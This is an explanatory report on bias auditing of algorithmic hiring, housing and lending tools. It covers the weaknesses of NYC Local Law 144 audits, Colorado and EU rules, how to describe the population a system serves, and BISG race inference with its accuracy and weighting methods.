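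The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Using the median can hide a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and 50 from each group score above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are from group A, group B's impact ratio is 0.33 for interviews but 1.00 in the audit.

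A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection, but the employer is responsible for making sure that an audit has taken place, according to Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance on Law*. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

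An auditor does not count as independent under the rule if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or if, during the audit, they work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had given early audits to another of their own departments and treated that department as independent.

#### Whose data the auditor may use

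With some exceptions, the rule requires "historical data", meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. All other data, including records of invented applicants, counts as test data. The rule gives three examples of how this works.

| Employer's situation | Own data alone | Pooled data from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
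| Has used it for six months and has too few records | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own records | Allowed |
| Has used it for three years and has enough records | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own records | Not allowed |

An employer may rely on test data only if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't specify how many records are enough. Statistical significance is a property of a result, and even a large sample may show no significant gap, so the auditor has to decide what the phrase means. An employer that relies on test data must explain in the summary why it used the data and where they came from.

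The rule sets no minimum for an employer's share of a pool, so the client with an impact ratio of 0.60 in the example above could comply by adding its 1,000 records to the vendor's other 99,000 and posting the pooled ratio.

Auditors can also choose which historical data to use, for example by limiting the period, as Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs* explains. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules as a whole also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

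Audits under the law leave out some of the people a tool affects. Workforce Bulletin notes that the law doesn't apply when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of CVs for people who haven't applied for a specific job. If the tool systematically passes over older women at that stage, these audits won't show it.

#### Very small categories

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

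The city's own example covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.79, and an auditor could omit that ratio because they make up just 0.7% of the applicants. Caution is statistically reasonable with a group of only 17 women. If the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, the ratio would have been 0.90.

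But a percentage is a poor way to identify unreliable figures, because precision depends mainly on the number of people. In a pool of a million applicants, the 2% threshold would let an auditor omit a category of 19,000. In the city's second example, which has only 168 applicants, a category of four men is above the threshold and stays in. A minimum number of people would be a better test.

### What happened under Local Law 144

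#### Few employers posted audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for audits as a job applicant might. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers, and the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about hourly work.

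The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool in the same city and have different obligations, and an outsider cannot tell which of them the law covers. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

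The published audits also probably make the tools in use look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fell short of it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a plaintiff could use it as evidence.

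#### The audits often say little about the employer

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

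Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to repeat results from the same analyses. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, some of which was useless for learning how a tool treats real applicants. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another audit used data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

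Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each impact ratio under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%. Even the lower figure is high enough that readers shouldn't treat a published pass as settled.

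#### The city rarely enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

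The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. The department agreed to check audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year, but not to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. This is a serious weakness because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

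Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff.

### Colorado removes its assessment duty

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering decisions about jobs, housing, lending, health care and other services. It would have required deployers to manage the risk of discrimination and carry out impact assessments. On May 14, 2026, weeks before those duties were due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law, so deployers never had to complete an assessment under it.

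The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* warned soon after the signing that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The law places duties on vendors and deployers but does not require either to test for bias. Vendors must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and tell them about significant updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

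The liability rules may encourage testing anyway. In claims under the state's discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between vendor and deployer according to their relative fault. A vendor is generally not liable if the deployer used the system outside its documented purpose. The law also voids contract terms that would shift this liability to the other party. As Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* points out, both sides may want test results to show that they took reasonable care.

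This gives vendors an incentive to state precisely what they tested. If a vendor's documents say it validated a screening tool only on applicants without housing vouchers, a landlord who uses it on voucher holders will probably bear more of the fault. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and documentation duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing them.

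### The EU's rules on representative data

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than either US law to requiring a match between the data and the people served. Article 10 requires vendors of "high-risk" systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Vendors must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

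The data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. For example, a vendor selling rural clinics in Portugal a tool that predicts which patients will miss appointments might need Portuguese records (geographical), records from clinics rather than large hospitals (contextual), and records of patients who book and cancel in similar ways (behavioural). Article 42 presumes that the vendor meets this requirement if it has trained and tested the system on data reflecting the intended setting.

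These rules cover data and do not limit how much error rates can differ between groups. A system can still make more errors about a group that is well represented in its data, for example because the recorded outcomes are less accurate for that group. The vendor also defines the system's intended purpose, and for most listed uses, including hiring and credit, it assesses its own compliance. Deployers have a narrower duty to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

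The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and emergency medical triage. The list doesn't include tenant screening by private landlords, although a tool that evaluates creditworthiness could fall under the credit entry. A separate high-risk category covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

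None of these data requirements apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A deployer buying a system before then can still ask for the evidence that Article 10 will require.

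### The dispute over disparate impact

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure disparate impact, but the consequences of finding it depend on discrimination law, which is in dispute. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, including under Title VII. The order also requires a review of pending cases and existing court orders that rely on it, and asks the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

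The order's rationale is that employers facing liability for unequal results will consider race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate impact liability in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that it removes unnecessary barriers and can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They also stress that it covers only unjustified harm.

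The business necessity defence partly addresses the objection in the order, because an employer with a valid test does not have to equalise its results. But if proving validity costs more than adjusting the results, some employers will adjust them instead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to justify a gap.

The attorneys general have the stronger argument on the limits of presidential power. They say that the President and federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes, or use executive orders to change protections under federal or state law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a person can still sue an employer under it even if federal agencies stop pursuing these cases. The Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading of Title VII could matter more, but only if courts adopt it. Separate federal rules also cover housing (the Department of Housing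 and Urban Development's discriminatory effects rule), credit (Regulation B) and health care (Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act).

The guidance creates no new obligations and does not bind courts, but the officials who issued it enforce their states' civil rights laws. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair. A deployer in one of those 14 states should assume that a gap it cannot justify still carries legal risk, even if federal agencies are unlikely to pursue it.

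## Describing the people served and the conditions of use

An audit should start with a written description of the people the system serves and the conditions in which the deployer uses it. The auditor should finish the description before seeing any results by group. Otherwise someone can choose the records that give the best impact ratio, and New York's rules do not prevent this.

Take an invented landlord company that screens 10,000 applicants a year with a vendor's score. It owns 20 buildings, each with about 500 applicants. About 400 applicants (4%) belong to one smaller racial group, and 1,500 (15%) have housing vouchers, a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. The company would write its description in six steps:

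1. State which decision the score informs and who makes it.
2. Count the people at each stage between wanting a home and getting a decision.
3. Choose the unit to test, such as a building or the whole company.
4. Compare the people scored with an outside benchmark.
5. Record the conditions of use, such as the cut-off score.
6. Ask people affected by the decisions what the records leave out, and revise the description.

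A vendor's assurance that its data are "representative" cannot replace a description of the people served and the conditions of use, because the word has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) contrast two of them in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in the same proportion, or it can provide coverage, with enough people from every relevant group whatever their proportions.

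Researchers trained income-prediction models on miniature and coverage samples from California. The miniature gave better predictions for Californians, and one type of coverage sample gave better predictions in 41 of the 50 other places tested. The landlord could use both kinds. A miniature would show how the score affects its applicants as a whole, but one with 500 applicants would include only about 20 people from the smaller group.

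### From eligible people to decisions

The company's records might give the following counts.

| Stage | Everyone | Voucher holders | Who leaves before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible to rent | Unknown | Unknown | People who never see the advert or expect a refusal |
| Inquired | 16,000 | 4,000 | Callers whom an agent discourages, or who cannot pay the application fee |
| Started an application | 11,500 | 1,900 | People who cannot supply a document |
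| Scored | 10,000 | 1,500 | People who withdraw or find another home |
| Received a decision | 9,500 | 1,350 | |

The served population is the 10,000 people the system scored. It includes the 500 who left before a decision, since an agent may have stopped returning their calls after seeing a low score.

Of the voucher holders who inquired, 38% reached the scoring stage, compared with 71% of other people. Suppose the score then recommends 60% of the people scored in each group. The score's impact ratio is then 1.00, yet 22.5% of voucher holders who inquired receive a recommendation, compared with 42.5% of others, a ratio of 0.53. An audit of the score would correctly find no gap, and the company would need a separate test of how its staff handle inquiries.

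Losses on this scale are realistic. In *A Pilot Study of Landlord Acceptance of Housing Choice Vouchers* (Cunningham, Galvez and colleagues, 2018), testers phoned landlords whose adverts appeared to meet the voucher programme's rent limits and asked whether they accepted vouchers. Across 3,780 calls, landlords refused outright 78% of the time in the Fort Worth area, 76% in Los Angeles, 67% in Philadelphia, 31% in Newark and 15% in Washington, D.C. A screening system's log would contain none of these refusals. The results show that a landlord cannot assume its own losses are small, although five areas do not give a national rate.

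Other people need credit but don't apply because they expect to be refused. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calls them "discouraged borrowers." They made up 8.5% of respondents in its survey in early 2025 (Tanzi, 2025, *Americans see growing risk they’ll get turned down for loans*) and 8% that October (EMARKETER, *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward*). Estimates vary by survey, and Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, put the share at 13% to 18% of US households in 2019, about as many as lenders rejected.

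Some people don't apply for a loan because they expect a refusal, and whether they are right matters a great deal for an audit. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups want a loan, and a lender's system would approve 700 in group A and 500 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. Everyone in group A applies, but 250 people in group B do not.

- If the system would have refused all 250, it approves 500 of the 750 who apply, or 67%. The measured ratio rises to 0.95.
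- If it would have approved 44% of them, it approves 390 of the 750, or 52%. The measured ratio is 0.74.

In the first case, the lender passes the four-fifths rule only because people its system would refuse did not apply. The 44% is Ladeira's estimate of the share of discouraged borrowers who would have got a credit card. It comes from a model of people who did apply, so it assumes that discouraged borrowers with the same recorded characteristics would have fared equally well. Ladeira also cites a study by Jappelli, based on 1983 data, which found that lenders would have rejected most discouraged borrowers. An auditor should therefore report that the size of discouragement's effect is unknown.

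US lenders now have less legal reason to check whether they discourage applicants. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its fair lending rule so that the ban on discouraging applicants focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A statement that only creates a negative impression can still change who applies, and therefore who is included in the audit.

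### Choosing the unit

The unit should match how the deployer makes decisions. People belong in the same unit if the same version of the system scores them, the same cut-off applies to them, and the same staff or policy determines the outcome.

| How the deployer decides | Unit |
|---|---|
| A lender has one policy for car loans and another for credit cards | Loan product |
| Each clinic chooses which flagged patients to call | Clinic |
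| A landlord's head office sets one cut-off for all buildings | Whole company, for the score |
| Regional managers can override the score | Region, for the final decision |

The Philadelphia area in the voucher study is an example of a unit that is too wide. It combined the city, which had a law against refusing voucher holders, with neighbouring Bucks County, which had no such law, so the average refusal rate of 67% may not be accurate for either place.

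A unit can also have too few applicants to measure reliably. If the smaller group's applicants are spread evenly, each of the landlord's 20 buildings has about 20 of them a year. If five regional managers each handle overrides for four buildings, the company can group the buildings by region. Each region then has 2,000 applicants a year, including about 80 from the smaller group, and the grouping matches how the company makes override decisions. The company should choose this grouping in advance, because there are many ways to combine 20 buildings and some will give a better ratio than others.

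It should still record the building on every file, because treatment can vary within a region. In Fort Worth, landlords refused vouchers in 85% of calls about homes in low-poverty neighbourhoods and 67% of calls about homes in high-poverty ones. The auditor can then examine a building separately if it produces many complaints.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote an opinion paper by Kelly and colleagues that recommends a separate local test set for each health care provider. Even a single provider may be too broad a unit, since a hospital that uses the same risk score in its emergency department and its outpatient clinics makes different kinds of decisions about different kinds of patients in each setting.

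### Benchmarks and their gaps

The deployer's log is the best source on the people the system served, because it records each person who received a score. Outside data help show who is missing from the log.

| Source | What it describes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's log | People scored, with cut-offs and overrides | People who left earlier; often race, language and disability |
| Census and household surveys | People who could apply | Undercounted groups; imprecise figures for small areas |
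| Public mortgage data | Applicants to other lenders nearby | People who never applied; most other kinds of loan |
| Hospital discharge records | Patients treated in the region | People who needed care and did not get it |

The census misses some groups more than others. *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) compares the census with a follow-up survey. The census undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99%, Black people by 3.30% and Native Americans living on reservations by 5.64%, and it overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64% and Asian people by 2.62%. It also undercounted renters by 1.48% and slightly overcounted homeowners. The undercount of renters matters to a landlord, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists renters among the groups persistently undercounted since 1990.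 The differences between groups grew between 2010 and 2020, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023).

For most audits, though, the undercount is a minor source of error. If Hispanic people make up 20% of an area and the census misses 5% of them but counts everyone else correctly, their share in the data is 19.2%. Local errors may be larger than the national average, but choosing the wrong comparison group can easily cause a larger error. The landlord should compare its applicants with renters in the same area and rent bracket who could afford its homes, with a voucher if they have one.

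Public data on US mortgage lending include refused applications, but small-business loans have no equivalent yet. The CFPB has set January 1, 2028 as the compliance date for its rule on collecting data about those loans.

Health care research data can come from only a few places. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of US studies that trained clinical models. In that review, 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. A hospital in one of those 34 states has a particular reason to describe its own patients before relying on a vendor's results.

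### Demographic benchmarking

Demographic benchmarking compares each group's share of a system's records with the share an auditor would expect. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, set out the method, which is part of an auditing platform that their company, Eticas AI, sells. Write P for a group's expected share and R for its actual share. The method then uses three figures:

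demographic disparity = P − R, for one group

total demographic disparity = sum of |P − R| over all groups

normalised demographic disparity = average of |P − R| / P over all groups

Suppose the smaller group makes up 6% of renters who could afford the landlord's homes but 4% of the people the system scores. The disparity of 2 percentage points adds little to the total, but it is a third of the group's expected share. The normalised figure gives more weight to gaps like this. It can also exaggerate them, because a group with an expected share of 0.1% and an actual share of 0.3% contributes 200% to the average.

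An auditor can use the method early and repeat it with little effort because it needs neither outcomes nor access to the model. Its results depend heavily on the benchmark population. Galdon Clavell and colleagues applied it to three hiring tools, using the applicant counts in audits published under New York's law. In the audit of a tool from ADP, a payroll and software company, Black people made up 24.9% of applicants, which is 12 percentage points above their share of the US population aged 16 and over but less than 5 points above their share in New York City. The researchers used national figures because the published audits did not include where applicants lived.

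A benchmark for the right city may still not represent the people a system serves. The paper counts everyone aged 16 and over as the active workforce, including retired people. In the audit of RippleMatch, a recruitment platform for students and recent graduates, Asian people made up 61% of applicants, compared with 7% of the national benchmark. The paper acknowledges that the kinds of job on a platform and the employers that use it could explain such differences.

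Galdon Clavell and colleagues also compare each group's share of favourable outputs with its expected share, which mixes up who applied with how the system treated them. ADP's tool selected Black applicants at about 0.94 times the rate for white applicants. Black applicants made up 24.9% of applicants and received 24.4% of the favourable outputs, while white applicants made up 40.7% and received 42.3%. Yet the tool might seem to favour Black applicants, because their share of favourable outputs was almost twice their share of the national population.

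A close match with the benchmark does not rule out a problem either, because incomes within each group can still differ. The landlord should investigate the earlier stages if there is a mismatch, and separately measure how the score treats different groups.

### Conditions of use

Two landlords can serve people with identical demographics and still get different results from the same system. The description should therefore cover how people apply, what information the system receives about them and what staff do with its output.

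Income source is the most important condition for voucher holders. Suppose an applicant earns $1,500 a month and the rent is $1,800, or 120% of income. If a voucher pays $1,350, the applicant owes $450, or 30% of income. A score that leaves out the voucher understates what the applicant can pay. Tenants alleged this flaw in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent. An auditor cannot tell from race, sex and age alone whether a score leaves out vouchers.

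An applicant's language, disability or device can also affect the inputs. An applicant who misreads an English-only form may enter yearly income in a box for monthly income. Disability benefits may not appear in a payroll database. Someone applying on a phone may be unable to upload a payslip, and the system may then treat the missing income as zero. The company should record which languages and devices its application supports, and what the system does with a blank field.

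The company should also record its cut-off and every change to it. If managers can override the score, the company should record who may do so and whether they can approve people below the cut-off, refuse people above it, or both.

The company may change the purpose of the score after buying it. A landlord might first use it to accept or refuse tenants and later to set deposits. Accepted tenants could then face a disadvantage that an audit of acceptances would miss. The intended outcome also needs a definition because, as Singh and colleagues warn, the outcome an auditor collects may differ from the one used to build the model. If the vendor's score predicts eviction filings but the landlord cares about unpaid rent, error rates for the two outcomes could differ.

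### Asking the people affected

The people who use a score and the people it affects often have different interests, as the American Civil Liberties Union noted in a comment on draft federal guidance about AI bias (ACLU, 2021). In housing, the landlord uses the score, but the applicant may lose a home because of it. The ACLU argued that affected communities should take part at every stage, including the decision whether to adopt a tool.

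Its comment is a policy argument and does not test whether consultation improves audits. There is still a strong practical case for consultation, because the deployer's data is missing some of the relevant people and harms. The landlord could interview people who abandoned an application, along with tenant groups, disability organisations and the local housing authority, which issues the vouchers. Useful questions include what stopped applicants from finishing, which documents they could not provide and what happened while they waited.

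The auditor can use the answers to add groups and measures to the audit. If several voucher holders say that an agent told them to look elsewhere, the company can start recording who has a voucher at the first inquiry. If others say their vouchers expired during a long review, the auditor should measure the time to a decision for each group, because an ordinary table of selection rates counts someone approved after their voucher expired as a success.

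Interviews cannot show how common a problem is, since people who agree to talk may have had unusual experiences. The auditor should use interviews to decide what to count. Consultation is most useful before the description is final, while the company can still change the unit or collect another data field.

### The landlord's description

The company's finished page might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
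|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to offer a tenancy. The company does not use the score to set rents or deposits. |
| System | The vendor's tenant score, version 4.1, from 0 to 100. Head office recommends refusal below 60 at all 20 buildings. |
| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2025. The version and cut-off did not change. |
| Served population | All 10,000 people scored, including 500 who left before a decision. |
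| Groups | About 400 people (4%) in the smaller racial group and 1,500 (15%) with vouchers. The company does not yet know how many belong to both. |
| Unit | The whole company for the score, and five regions for final decisions. Each file also names the building. |
| Before scoring | 16,000 people inquired, including 4,000 with vouchers. Agents asked about vouchers but did not record race. |
| Benchmark | Renters in the area who could afford the homes, with any voucher they have. Household surveys put the smaller group at 6% of them. |
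| Application | Online only, in English and Spanish. The system treats missing income as zero. |
| Vouchers | The score compares the full rent with the applicant's own income and leaves out the voucher. |
| Overrides | Regional managers may approve people below 60 but may not refuse people above it for a low score. |
| Outcome | The vendor predicts an eviction filing within a year. The company also records unpaid rent. |
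| People consulted | Two tenant groups, a disability organisation, the housing authority and 12 people who abandoned applications. |
| Known gaps | No record of disability or preferred language, and no data on people who never inquired. |
| Limits | Results will apply to people scored in these buildings under this version and cut-off. |

The company can now ask the vendor, for example, how many voucher holders were in the national audit file and which cut-off the auditor tested. If the file contained no voucher holders, the vendor's impact ratio is no evidence about how the score treats 1,500 of the company's applicants.

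## Finding out which group each person belongs to

The landlord estimates that about 400 of its 10,000 applicants belong to the smaller racial group. To calculate that group's selection rate, an auditor has to know which applicants belong to it, or at least how likely each applicant is to belong. The auditor can ask applicants, match them to another organisation's records, have an observer judge by appearance, or infer the group from names and addresses.

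| Method | Accuracy | Who is missing | Consent | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The standard for judging the others | People who decline to answer | Each person decides | May the deployer ask? |
| Linked records | Good if the match is right and the other file holds self-reports | People absent from the other file | Often given for another purpose | May the other organisation share its file? |
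| Observer coding | Captures how a person looks to someone else | People nobody met or photographed | Usually none | May the deployer record a label the person did not give? |
| Statistical inference | Good for some groups, close to guessing for others | People whose surname or address is not in the reference data | Usually none | Will a regulator or court accept an estimate? |

Self-report is usually the best choice. Linked records can replace it in some places. For example, six southern US states record self-reported race in their voter files, but matching people to those files would miss non-citizens and anyone else who has not registered. Observer coding is suitable when the decision depended on how someone perceived a person's race, as when a letting agent turned people away after meeting them. It is a poor fit for a scoring system that has no information about the applicant's appearance.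 Statistical inference is mainly for deployers that cannot ask, such as most US lenders outside the mortgage market.

### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is the standard method of inference in the United States. Write s for a person's surname, g for the area where they live and r for a racial or ethnic group. Bayes' rule gives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / sum over every group r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s)

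Census tables do not show where people of each race and surname live, so P(g | r, s) is unavailable. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the area. This assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. The assumption is only roughly true because relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the agency applied the method to lenders:

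1. Look up the surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the population.
2. Take the racial mix of people with that surname as the starting probabilities. For example, 73% of people called Smith are non-Hispanic white.
3. Find the small census area that contains the address, or the ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
4. For each group, find the share of its national population living in that area.
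5. Multiply each starting probability by the matching share, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. Weighting each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 for Black and 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.8/(1.8 + 0.4), or about 82%.

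The area need not be mostly Black. In 2010, 12% of US adults were Black and 67% were non-Hispanic white, so an area where Black adults are three times as likely to live as white adults has about 36 Black adults for every 67 white ones. An analyst who mistakenly multiplied by the area's racial mix would get a probability of 45%.

The 82% also describes residents with that surname, who may differ from applicants. If Black residents are half as likely as white residents to apply for the product, the odds drop from 4.5 to 2.25 and the probability to 69%. Like a vendor's national file, BISG relies on a reference population that may not match the people served.

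### How often it is right

Researchers test BISG on records that include self-reported race. The CFPB used 190,435 mortgage applications. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Dasanaike (2026) used records of more than 38 million voters in the six southern states in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*. Both voter studies tested a version that adds first names, and the table shows the share of each group that this version labelled correctly.

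| Group | Correlation with reported race, mortgage applicants | Correct, North Carolina | Correct, men in six states | Correct, women in six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Black | 0.70 | 65% | 76% | 78% |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 79% | 86% | 79% |
| Asian | 0.83 | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.06 | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

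BISG still improves on using surname or address alone. For Black mortgage applicants, the correlation was 0.40 with surname only and 0.58 with address only. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) also found BISG to be the best predictor among the methods tested on mortgage data. BISG is nearly useless for American Indian applicants, so an auditor should not report a BISG-based result for them.

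A single accuracy figure can mislead. Xin and colleagues give a figure of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who reported being Black. The method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and almost a third as white.

The CFPB's method also overcounted Black applicants. Its probabilities added up to 7.5% of the sample, although only 6.2% had reported being Black. The car dealers' association NADA, which opposed the agency's use of the method in auto lending, cites a study that put the overcount at 41%. NADA's explanation is that people who apply for credit are not a random sample of their neighbourhood, which is sound even though the association had an interest in the result.

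The method produces no estimate for some people. The CFPB had to exclude 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the census list. These exclusions are unlikely to be random. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024), the list omits many minority surnames because few people have them.

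### Segregation, surnames and marriage

An address helps only where groups live apart. If an area holds the same share of the country's Black and white populations, the ratio in the worked example is 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. In a segregated city, addresses improve the estimates on average but produce errors for people who live outside their group's usual areas. Xin and colleagues found that the method labelled too many people Black in ZIP codes with relatively many Black residents and too few elsewhere.

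Accuracy also depends on the size of the area. Xin and colleagues used the racial mix of ZIP codes, while Dasanaike used that of single census blocks. This difference probably explains part of the higher accuracy for Black voters in the six-state study.

Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on address to tell them apart. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, but a surname can mislead when a woman takes her husband's. Dasanaike tested this with North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using the earlier surname raised the share labelled correctly from 11% to 51% for Hispanic women and from 14% to 40% for Asian women.

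Such errors bias an audit if these women fare differently from others in their group. Let m be the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. Let a₁ be the average probability that BISG gives these women of belonging to their own group, and a₀ the same average for the group's other women. Let δ be the other women's selection rate minus that of the women with such surnames. Ignoring women of other groups, Dasanaike derives:

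bias = m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁) / (m × a₁ + (1 − m) × a₀) × δ

About 13% of Asian women in the six states have such a surname. If a₁ is 0.15, a₀ is 0.65 and the selection rates differ by 10 percentage points, the estimate for Asian women is wrong by about 1 point. An error of that size is tolerable in most audits, but it could turn a narrow pass into a fail, and it adds to the method's other errors.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which adapts BISG for LinkedIn, cites reports that BISG is also less accurate for younger people, possibly because it relies on old census data. A landlord near a university has more reason to be cautious about these estimates, since many applicants are likely to be young.

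### Likeliest group or probabilities as weights

An auditor can use BISG's probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough, and drops anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group. Weighting counts each person partly in each group, so an applicant with an 82% probability of being Black and an 18% probability of being white counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one. The choice between the two methods can change the measured gap between groups more than any flaw in the probabilities.

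*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how thresholding can exaggerate a gap in approval rates, using an example of two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. The auditor knows the makeup of each neighbourhood and where each person lives, but not which group each person belongs to. Thresholding assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood, which gives approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B. Weighting recovers the true rates by counting each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, and each person in the poorer one as 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B.

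Weighting works here because people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Suppose instead that the lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% of group A and 10% of group B in the poorer one.

| Measured gap in approval rates | Neighbours treated alike | Group A favoured within each neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
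| True gap | 40 points | 50 points |
| Thresholding | 100 points | 62 points |
| Weighting | 40 points | 25 points |

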